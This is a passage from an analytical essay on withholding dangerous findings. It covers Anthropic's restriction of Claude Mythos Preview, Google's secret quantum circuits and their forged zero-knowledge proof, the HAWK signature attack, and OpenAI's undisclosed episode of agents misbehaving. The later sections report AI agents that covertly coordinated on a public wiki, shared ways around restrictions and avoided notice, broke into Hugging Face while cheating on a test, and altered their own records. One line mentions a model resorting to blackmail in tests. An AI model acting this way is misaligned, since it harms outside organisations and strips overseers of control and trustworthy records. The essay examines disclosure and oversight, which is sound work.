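This criticism was strongest in April. The June expansion added water, power and healthcare. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced wider access for security teams and a $35 million fund for open-source software. Anthropic itself thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools.

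However, somebody had to decide quickly, and no public body was ready to. Anthropic was in discussions with American officials and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the project. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, argues that governments should treat models like Mythos as an urgent national security risk. But government control has problems too, since the export controls cut off defenders along with everyone else, and the officials behind them were another small group.

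Anthropic was probably right to restrict Claude Mythos Preview without waiting for permission, because a short restriction is easy to undo. That argument weakens the longer the restriction lasts, and other companies have begun to restrict their models too. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice of a TIME article, mentions GPT-Rosalind as another model with restricted access.

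### When to hold back a model

In May 2019, OpenAI listed the factors it weighed, including how easily people could use each version of GPT-2, how soon others would publish a copy, whether anyone was misusing it, and how much demand there was for good uses. The two cases differ most in another factor, whether defenders can use the knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe warned in 2020 that AI researchers were borrowing arguments from computer security, where programmers can patch a flaw. Programmers can't patch a convincing fake article, which weakened both the critics' case for releasing GPT-2 to help defenders and OpenAI's case for delay, since people could do little with the extra time. Mythos Preview finds flaws that programmers can patch, so giving defenders a head start made much more sense.

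| | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Hand-picked text and plausible fears | Working attacks, and flaws that outside firms confirmed |
| Outside checking | Four research partners, with OpenAI's approval needed to publish | Partners, a government institute, academic tests and hash commitments |
| Time bought | About six months until a public copy, nine until full release | Nine weeks until a safeguarded successor; unrestricted versions still for vetted users in November |
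| Commercial interest | Publicity and recruitment; partners got a free, non-commercial licence | Publicity and paid access |

Both companies had something to gain from appearing to have a dangerously powerful model. Anthropic had more to gain because it was also selling access. Once the free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they put in and $125 per million that came out. They could buy access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of them launch partners. But Anthropic also gave up general sales of its best model, which would be an expensive way to advertise. Its motives matter less than OpenAI's did, because outsiders have tested its main claim.

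A developer has a good case for holding a model back if tests show that it enables harm people could not otherwise do, if few others have a similar model, and if defenders can use the delay. In April 2026 Mythos Preview met these conditions reasonably well, while GPT-2 met only the second, and only briefly. A developer should also say in advance what would end the restriction, as American officials must when they put a release date on a new secret. OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again after six months. Anthropic named better safeguards as its condition but set no test for them.

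## Google's hidden quantum circuits, 2026

Researchers at Google found how a future quantum computer could use far fewer resources to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin. On 30 March 2026, a week before Anthropic published its hashes for Mythos Preview, they published a mathematical proof that they had such a design but kept the design itself secret. This was a stronger way than hashes to prove a claim without revealing the details. About two months later, a researcher in France published a similar design, and the Google researcher who had made the original discovery concluded that hiding it had been the wrong approach.

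### What Google found

A Bitcoin owner has a private key, a very large secret number, and a public key, which others may see. The public key is a point on a mathematical curve. The owner's software computes this point by adding a fixed starting point to itself, under a special addition rule, as many times as the private key specifies. Shortcuts make this quick, but no ordinary computer can feasibly work backwards from the public key to the private one. A large quantum computer could, using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994, and a thief with such a machine could then spend the owner's coins. Similar elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, software updates and electronic passports.

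No existing quantum computer is large enough for this attack. The size of the machine it needs depends mainly on the number of logical qubits and the number of Toffoli gates, which *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) explains for general readers. A logical qubit is a reliable unit of quantum memory, which engineers would build from hundreds of error-prone physical qubits. A Toffoli gate is a basic operation that flips one qubit if two others are both 1. These gates are so demanding to run on real hardware that their number largely determines how long the attack takes.

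The Google team had two circuit designs. One needed at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) compares them with earlier published designs. One of the earlier designs used about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits as Google's. Another needed only 1,100 qubits, but its more than 100 billion gates would take far too long to run.

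Google's researchers estimate that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could run either circuit, about a twentieth of the earlier estimate. On such hardware, which nobody has built, the 70 million gates would take about 18 minutes, and a thief could do half the work before choosing a victim. The remaining half would take about nine minutes, while Bitcoin takes ten on average to record a payment. A thief could see a payment, work out the private key and redirect the money before it went through.

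### The decision to hide the circuits

Craig Gidney of Google made the discovery around the middle of 2025. In his blog post *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he says he meant to publish it, as he had done with similar improvements, because defenders need to know what resources an attack would require. People objected this time, but he does not name them or say who made the final decision.

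They worried that quantum computers able to break codes might arrive within a few years. Gidney thought this unlikely but put the chance above 10%, which he considered high enough that anyone responsible for security should act on it. (Rabi had made much the same argument to Fermi about a chain reaction in 1939.) If the machines did come soon, some companies, especially hardware makers, would not have replaced their cryptography in time, and a published circuit might help attackers more than defenders. The usual practice of warning a vendor privately and waiting for a patch also seemed unlikely to work when so many systems needed fixing.

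As a compromise, the team published the computing resources the attack would need, with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information that makes it true. Gidney was easy to persuade, partly because he had always wanted to publish a zero-knowledge proof. The team did not expect the secret to last the year. Babbush and Neven say Google also consulted the US government. Nine people wrote the paper, including one from the Ethereum Foundation, which supports another cryptocurrency, and one from Stanford University.

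### What the proof shows and hides

*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, an article by the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and prints 5. A zero-knowledge proof can convince anyone that the program ran correctly and printed 5, without giving any hint of whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

Google's secret input was a circuit instead of two numbers, and its program was a tester, which worked as follows:

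1. It computed a hash of the circuit file and made the hash public, so that Google could not substitute another circuit later.
2. It used the contents of the file to generate 9,024 test inputs.
3. It simulated the circuit on every input and checked each answer.
4. It counted the qubits and the average number of Toffoli gates, and checked that both were within the published limits.

Other software turned a record of this run into a short proof that anyone could verify. The circuits use only operations that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently, so Google did not need a quantum computer.

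A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would have at most a 0.99^9,024 chance, or about 1 in 10^39, of passing all 9,024 tests. A circuit that passes could still be wrong on a few inputs, but Shor's algorithm usually works despite such errors. Google could not choose easy tests, because changing the circuit file changes the inputs. Someone could keep making meaningless changes to the file until a faulty circuit happened to pass, but this would take about 10^39 attempts for a circuit that was wrong 1% of the time. It would take only about 8,000 attempts for one that was wrong 0.1% of the time, so the proof guarantees only that the circuit is mostly correct.

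The tests cover a single addition of two points, the most expensive step in the attack. The cost of the full attack follows from a formula that was already well known:

total Toffoli gates = 28 × (gates per addition + 3 × 2^16)

The attack would need 32 additions to process two 256-bit numbers 16 bits at a time, and known shortcuts reduce that to 28. The proof shows that the smaller circuit uses at most 2.7 million gates per addition. Including the gates needed to look up precomputed points, the total is about 81 million, which is within the published 90 million. The proof does not cover the estimates of physical qubits or running time, which depend on assumptions about hardware.

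Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that the proof reveals two general features of their method, both common in earlier work. They also note the irony that the proof itself relies on elliptic curves, so a large enough quantum computer could forge it.

This way of withholding a finding is more informative than a bare hash or a redacted paper, because outsiders can check the most important claim without learning the secret. But it only works for claims that a program can test.

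### The forged proof

Within about two weeks, Trail of Bits used bugs it had found in Google's tester to produce a proof of an apparently much better circuit, with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Google's software accepted the proof.

Each operation in a circuit file has a number identifying its type. The tester did not check that these numbers were valid, and certain invalid ones made it perform a Toffoli gate without counting it. It also let a circuit use the same qubit as both the input and output of a gate, so the company could erase qubits, which a real quantum circuit cannot do with such a gate. The forged circuit actually performed about six million Toffoli gates per addition, more than twice as many as Google's.

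Google fixed the bugs, and Babbush and colleagues posted a revised paper on 15 April. Their circuits had not changed, and Trail of Bits agreed that the scientific claims still stood. But until the fix, a dishonest team could have produced an equally convincing proof, so readers who accepted the claims were relying on Google's reputation as well as its mathematics. Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers.

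The error did not last long because Google had published the tester, which contained the mistake, even though it kept the circuits secret. Outsiders could therefore study the tester, a chance that the botulism researchers did not have.

### How long the secret lasted

*Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), published on 1 June, described circuits that used about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and up to about 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher, who works at the French research institute Inria, also published his code. Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, counts 63 days between Google's paper and Schrottenloher's.

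The main idea came from the Google team itself. Adding two points requires dividing large numbers in modular arithmetic, and Euclid's algorithm can do this in many simple steps. A quantum circuit must keep enough information to reverse every step, which takes up many qubits. The team's technique runs the algorithm once, saving only a compact record of the choices it made, then replays that record to finish the calculation. The team had published this technique in autumn 2025, in a paper on a different quantum algorithm that also relied on multiplication. Gidney says they knew that anyone who read their earlier papers could make the connection.

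Schrottenloher considered Google's reasons for secrecy outside the scope of his paper and followed the field's usual practice of making results reproducible. Google had urged other teams to hide such circuits too, but as in the unilateralist's curse, one researcher who disagreed was enough to end the secrecy.

Others soon improved on both designs. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open competition in which more than 100 people, working with AI agents, tried to reduce the product of a circuit's qubit and Toffoli gate counts. By 26 July the best score was less than half that of Google's circuit with the fewest gates, and it later fell further.

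That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because contestants could design circuits with one of the two points known in advance, which is not possible in the full attack. They could also make meaningless changes to get easier test inputs. The organisers therefore adapted the best July circuit to the harder task and tested it on 100,000 random inputs. It was correct on 99.8% of them, and its score was still about 35% lower than Google's.

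| Circuit for adding two points | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Published in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | No |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | No |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Yes |
| Long and colleagues, adapted for the full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Yes |

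Two of the people who had withheld Google's circuits later helped to publish better ones. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation was an author of both Google's paper and the competition's, and Gidney reviewed drafts of the competition's paper.

### Announcement as a clue

Gidney gives three reasons to expect the method to fail even if the team's earlier papers had not given the idea away. The first is that refusing to share a solution attracts attention. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thinks wide publicity could increase the number of people working on a problem a hundredfold. He says the competition was a direct consequence of Google's paper.

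His second reason is that knowing a solution exists can be enough for someone to find it. He recalls George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Flerov guessed at the American bomb project from only an absence of papers, but Google's rivals had exact figures to aim for. They knew a better circuit was possible and could tell when they had matched it.

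The third is that criminals or governments can learn from a proof whom to threaten for the answer. This would matter most once machines could carry out the attack. Gidney concludes that the approach has many drawbacks and negligible benefits, and that "we should just publish openly".

His first two reasons are objections to announcing the result at all. If Google had published the figures without proof, rivals who believed them would still have learned that the attack was possible with a smaller machine. Complete silence would have avoided this, but defenders would have continued to overestimate how large a machine an attacker needed. Open publication would also have attracted attention, but there would have been no secret left to endanger.

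The dates fit Gidney's view that the announcement was a clue. Nobody published a matching circuit in the ten months or so between his discovery and Google's paper, and then one appeared two months later. But the team's other paper was also unavailable for the first few of those ten months. Several groups were already working on the problem too, and one Chinese team posted its own space-saving method, with code, within days of Google's announcement. Schrottenloher might have found his circuit in 2026 even without the announcement.

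### Whether two months had any value

Google had a good reason to publish its estimate of the resources the attack needs while withholding the circuit. Defenders mostly need the estimate, to judge how soon they must replace their cryptography, while an attacker needs the circuit. Babbush and colleagues argue that withholding it fits ordinary practice in computer security, where researchers often delay publication for longer if a flaw is hard to fix. They also wanted their figures to be credible, because unsupported claims about quantum attacks could damage confidence in a cryptocurrency. The proof was a reasonable way to support the figures, once its software worked.

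The secret had to last until quantum computers could run the circuit, or until people had stopped using the vulnerable cryptography. Google aims to replace its own by 2029, and a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, would allow the old methods until 2035. Some systems may never change. About 1.7 million bitcoins are held at an old type of address that exposes the public key, and if the owners have lost their private keys, nobody can move the coins to safety. A software embargo normally ends soon after a patch comes out. An embargo for elliptic curves would have to last years, and Google's team did not expect to manage that.

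The two-month delay therefore probably prevented no attacks, because no machine could use the circuit during that time. In the earlier formula, h was close to zero throughout T. The delay could still have helped if it had also pushed back all later work, leaving attackers two months behind when the first suitable machine appeared. But the publicity may have brought better circuits sooner, which would have helped attackers.

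It is also unclear which attackers the secrecy would have stopped. A government or company able to build a machine with hundreds of thousands of qubits could probably hire people to design the circuit. Hiding the circuit would mainly hinder someone who could rent or steal time on such a machine but lacked the expertise to design the circuit themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe worried about this middle group.

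Withholding the circuits also did little harm. Defenders had the figures from the start, and other researchers lost little time. Ivezic, whose consulting firm advises organisations on quantum risk, says Schrottenloher's open circuits finally gave security teams numbers they could use with confidence. That seems overstated, because the corrected proof had already established the main figures. But the proof could not reveal the method or let anyone build on it. Trail of Bits thinks no one can judge whether Google was right without seeing the circuit, but warns that proofs do not replace eventual disclosure, for which Google had set no date.

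If this secrecy was needless, it did little harm, and researchers learned something from the attempt about how well such proofs keep secrets. Gidney's opposition to repeating it is persuasive for circuits like these. He may not be right about every kind of finding, though, because this secret was unusually weak from the start.

### The attack on HAWK

In July 2026 Anthropic published the full details of another attack on cryptography. The target was HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way of proving who sent a message) meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was one of nine candidates left in a NIST competition for new standards. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that a company researcher working with Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

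HAWK hides a regular grid of points in many dimensions by transforming it, and an attacker has to recognise the grid. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had shown that anyone who knew a certain kind of symmetry in the grid could halve the scheme's security in bits. Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that this reduced the work needed to break one standard key size from 2^150 steps to at most 2^108. The attack is still impractical at that size, but HAWK is far less secure than its designers had claimed. The attack broke a much smaller practice version within hours on one server.

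Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, and they helped check the result. It also gave advance copies to the US government and companies. On 28 July it published the full attack with working code and posted it to NIST's public mailing list. Another cryptographer confirmed it within hours. HAWK was a candidate until 29 July, according to the conference talk *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists it as withdrawn. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that people could still use HAWK securely, but it would no longer be efficient enough to compete.

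Nobody depended on HAWK, so its designers could respond in a day without customers having to install anything, and attackers who read the paper had no targets. Publication also had a large benefit, because it kept a scheme that was weaker than advertised from becoming a standard. Elliptic curves, by contrast, have billions of users and take years to replace. Anthropic's openness about HAWK is therefore consistent with its decision to restrict Mythos Preview, which had found flaws in software that people were already using.

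Had the short delay before publication lasted much longer, others might have found the attack themselves. An anonymous preprint dated 17 July described a weaker attack on HAWK using a different method, and a forum post later credited it to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In the week of Anthropic's announcement, a human researcher also reached results similar to Mythos Preview's. Ducas says three or four earlier attacks had come very close.

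Anthropic asks what researchers should do if an AI model breaks a system people rely on, and says academics, governments and companies will have to answer that together. The attack on HAWK suggests researchers may have little time to consult privately, because rivals with similar models can start from the same published papers. But publishing such an attack immediately could expose every user before a replacement is ready. Researchers could warn people to change systems without describing the flaw, although Google's experience suggests others would learn from the warning where to look.

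## AI companies' unpublished safety findings

Google announced that it was hiding its quantum circuits, and Anthropic that it was restricting Mythos Preview, so outsiders could argue about those decisions. AI companies also make safety findings that they never mention. Outsiders usually learn of these from former staff or leaks, if at all. OpenAI did not tell the public that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had taken over a German website. A few researchers found out months later, in August 2026, while searching the web.

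### Why safety research goes unpublished

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. Former staff said the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors, or that might make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals.

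Accounts from other companies are mixed. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. A former policy researcher there said approval to publish had become harder to get, particularly for papers that described a problem without offering a solution. But another former employee said OpenAI's Superalignment team, since disbanded, had mostly been free to publish. At Anthropic, one researcher said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety work even if this hurt it commercially, although some work stayed internal. Another said in 2025 that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. We can't estimate what share of findings goes unpublished from these few, mostly anonymous recollections.

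A company may withhold a finding, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards, because it is dangerous. It may also withhold findings to keep a commercial advantage or avoid embarrassment. But most unpublished work is probably unpublished because nobody had time to write it up, since many results are small.

A company's reasons for withholding a safety finding are hard to separate. Methods for supervising very capable models can also make the models more useful, so a company might call the same paper dangerous, valuable or both. Sandhaus and colleagues concluded in 2025 that makers of self-driving cars are reluctant to share crash data partly because they see safety knowledge as a competitive edge. A company that publishes an embarrassing result can also fare worse than one that doesn't. When Anthropic reported that its model Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests, it got hostile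 news coverage that a rival with the same result could have avoided by keeping quiet.

A company's other actions can help outsiders guess why it withheld a finding. If it fears misuse, it can publish the result without the method, and if it fears competitors, it can still tell a regulator in confidence. A company that is short of time should be willing to share rough notes when asked. One that gives vague answers even to officials who ask directly is more likely to be worried about embarrassment or lawsuits.

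Ezell and Bucknall (2025), in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, look at what companies do instead of why they do it. Drawing on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries, they describe four types of practice:

- **Information generation:** influencing what research people do and how they do it.
- **Information visibility:** controlling who sees the results, inside and outside the company.
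- **Perceived credibility:** shaping how people interpret the evidence and how far they trust it.
- **Information acknowledgment:** avoiding or limiting recognition of a risk.

An AI company withholds safety findings in the usual sense only when it controls who can see them. It can also influence what gets studied, which is harder to catch because an investigation that nobody starts leaves no report to leak.

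### The German wiki

DSEwiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. By 2026 it was nearly abandoned, with about 20 edits in the previous decade. That May, OpenAI's agents began writing on it while they worked on timed web-research tasks. They used it as a message board to share answers, ways around OpenAI's restrictions and ways to avoid notice.

The episode overlapped with a more serious one in July, when other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The dates below come mainly from Willison's *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026) and OpenAI's own account of the breach, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

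| 2026 | The wiki | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents start posting on 24 May | Agents start leaving one another messages in an internal OpenAI software store, and a team notices in late May |
| June | A moderator starts cleaning up on 2 June; agents make about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June; activity stops on 22 June | Agents gain administrator access to the store on 26 June |
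| July | A last burst of edits on 1 and 2 July | OpenAI opens a security incident on 5 July and then resumes its tests; agents break into Hugging Face on 11 July; OpenAI discloses its role on 21 July |
| August | Outside researchers find the edits | OpenAI and outside reviewers publish reports on 26 August |
| September | Reuters reports the episode on 4 September, and OpenAI confirms it the next day | |

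The outside researchers included Sydney Von Arx, who runs a safety nonprofit called Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader. After the Hugging Face breach, they looked online for other signs of stray agents. They asked a Chinese AI model which kinds of software such agents might be able to write to, and its suggestions included old wikis. They then rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history.

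Seetharaman and Satter report more than 15,000 edits in the Reuters story *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. About half of the agents had given themselves names that suggested a link to OpenAI. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses.

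Any secret about the wiki was hard to keep from the start because the evidence was on a public website. Willison could not see why OpenAI would try to cover up something anyone could find. The researchers found the evidence about two months after most of the editing had stopped, which is roughly as long as Google's circuits stayed secret.

### Who at OpenAI knew, and when

Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Four people said that some investigators had wanted a wider inquiry but that others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted.

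OpenAI replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." This denial doesn't address whether anyone besides the lawyers resisted a wider inquiry, or when officials found out. But OpenAI had not yet seen the researchers' report, which Reuters and the researchers had declined to share. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, Fortune, 2026) describes executives pressuring employees to keep quiet, which goes further than what Reuters reported.

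The site's records point to an earlier date. On 21 June, someone using OpenAI's own network in San Francisco browsed the wiki as a person would, and the editing stopped the next day. The researchers infer that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. If so, somebody at OpenAI knew nearly 11 weeks before the public did. This fits the Reuters account if the staff who stopped the agents told senior officials only later. OpenAI's confirmation gave no dates. On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to ask when the company had found out about the agents' use of such sites, and when it had told its board's safety committee about the breaches.

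OpenAI has admitted to a similar failure over Hugging Face. One of its teams saw an agent using the message board in the software store in late May, but the leaders who handled the security incident on 5 July did not know about the board. They fixed the faults they knew about and let the tests resume. Within days the agents had rebuilt the board and used it to organise the break-in. OpenAI concedes that it should have acted sooner on some early signs.

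This is the problem of unshared information again, within a single company. The most valuable disclosure in June would probably have been to the company's own security team. If the people who visited the wiki had told that team that agents were finding ways to work together, the team would have had a reason to look for the same thing in July.

### What OpenAI told Congress and the European Commission

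On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach. They asked, among other things, how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission during training or tests. Casar (2026) quotes a footnote in OpenAI's 31 August reply that mentions "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", and complains that OpenAI neither described nor counted these activities.

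The wiki may have been one of those activities. If the Reuters account is right, officials already knew about it when the company replied. Casar's complaint is dated 2 September, two days before the story appeared, so he was objecting to a vague answer without knowing what it might have left out. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that OpenAI also declined to hand over the logs of the July breach.

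Anthropic also disappointed Rep. Casar, who had sent it similar questions about its own security lapses. According to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), a release from his office, Anthropic, like OpenAI, withheld its logs. It did not say how often its models had acted outside their permitted limits in the past year, or whether it had told anyone.

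The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived. OpenAI might have filed it promptly in June or only after Reuters started asking questions. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who has campaigned for AI regulation, asked whether the company had stonewalled Congress while answering Europe.

### Why OpenAI called it research

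OpenAI explained its decision in a statement on 5 September, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints in full. The company had traditionally treated misalignment, meaning a model's departure from what its developers intended, as "largely a research question". It published such findings in research papers and the documents that accompany new models. The Hugging Face breach had harmed another company's security, so OpenAI had followed its procedure for security incidents, contacted the victim and gone public the next day. It considered the wiki similar to misalignment cases it had already described.

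The distinction has some merit. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that one episode had security consequences for another company, while the other looked to OpenAI like a research finding. OpenAI had also published some relevant information in its August report on Hugging Face, which mentioned "rare cases" of agents in training finding unapproved ways to communicate and gave a made-up example similar to what happened on the wiki.

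The omission is harder to defend because the report already discussed unapproved communication that had occurred outside Hugging Face, in training. A spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki didn't belong in the report because it had nothing to do with Hugging Face. Without it, readers would not have learned that agents had filled a stranger's website with thousands of messages. Such cases may well be rare among OpenAI's training runs, but this one still left a moderator deleting the pages.

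The agents on the wiki were doing web research, not the cybersecurity tests that companies have often used to explain bad behaviour by agents. Those tests ask models to attack things. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that some of the agents on the wiki had tampered with the site in a way that amounted to attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputed. If he is right, the episode was partly a security incident by OpenAI's own definition.

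OpenAI's secrecy looks needless. The agents' messages included methods that someone else might copy, but the company could have described the episode without them, and its statement did not mention this danger. Lack of time is a more plausible explanation than fear of misuse, because OpenAI was still investigating a much worse breach. That would justify waiting a few weeks to publish a full account, but not answering a direct question from Congress with a vague footnote. Embarrassment probably played a part, although the evidence for that motive comes mainly from anonymous sources.

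### The terms of METR's review

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate the Hugging Face breach: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses the terms of the investigation with unusual openness.

The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions about the data and noted that it was incomplete. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents at work. They could not read all of this in the time available, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted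 free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and how OpenAI had conducted its investigation. The period began four days after the main activity on the wiki ended. The review therefore could not have shown whether the Hugging Face incident was part of a wider pattern, which METR listed as an open question.

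OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public, except for a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states at the top of its report that OpenAI made no other redactions that mattered to the report's conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but the statement is more useful than no statement at all.

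METR also worried about its own incentives, because it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting reviewers in future. It admits that this affected some of its drafting, editing and redaction choices, though it stands by its conclusions. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups have access only at the company's discretion. He wanted dozens of investigators who had no relationship to the company and could take as much time as they needed.

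Krueger's plan would produce better evidence, but no company has to accept it. The review still established that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that some 700 of them had joined the attack, and it described how agents had altered parts of their own records. OpenAI's control over the dates mattered more than its power to redact, because readers can allow for a redaction that METR discloses, but METR could not describe events it had never investigated.

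Future reviewers may have less evidence. METR relied heavily on the reasoning that agents write down as they work. Blumenthal notes that OpenAI described its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable", and that safety researchers had warned its technical changes could make similar investigations harder.

### The framework and the notices

On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that researchers had found more than 10 further websites that the agents had used without permission. OpenAI had already referred to "several internet sites" in its statement.

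On 16 September, OpenAI published the disclosure framework it had promised, along with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* explains which examples the company will report, how it will decide on disclosure and what each report will contain. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) says that OpenAI was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. That process could help prevent another failure like the one in May and June, when warnings did not reach the people who needed them.

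The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides whether an episode qualifies for reporting. It improves on having no stated standard, because outsiders can now compare a later revelation with what the company said it would report. OpenAI had already made a written commitment on external reporting in May 2026, in the section on critical safety incidents in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

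By 26 September, OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations that its agents had affected, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that some models "used internet access in unintended ways" or had lacked suitable restrictions, so a notice does not necessarily mean that agents had broken into anything. Hugging Face was still the most severe case OpenAI had found. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data and expected the work to take months.

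OpenAI could not disclose incidents it had not yet found, so its statement to Reuters on 4 September that it had disclosed the relevant incidents looks premature.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. On 9 October the company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

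The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face review and said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said he had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. They also feared that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

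Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Such details might help a reviewer understand how agents escaped, but they might also help an intruder. A company may reasonably want to control who receives them, even if the recipient is trustworthy. Nolan also points out that the information may have had nothing to do with the undisclosed incidents.

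Even if OpenAI was right about the rules, the dismissals could increase needless secrecy. A reviewer on site for six days depends on employees to explain the data and mention what is missing. If those employees can't tell which conversations might get them fired, they will probably say less. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing a general description of what the three did wrong, without the sensitive details.

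### What the law requires and protects

No American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki episode to the public. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI models, requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state. But Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover these events, and he wants lawmakers to expand them. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says the company called for SB 53 to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Monitoring would make a company more likely to notice such an episode, but would not by itself oblige the company to tell anyone.

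American officials can also demand information after the fact. California's attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena around the start of October, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic. Casar's and Blumenthal's letters were only requests.

European law is stricter. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Under a code of practice that OpenAI signed, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

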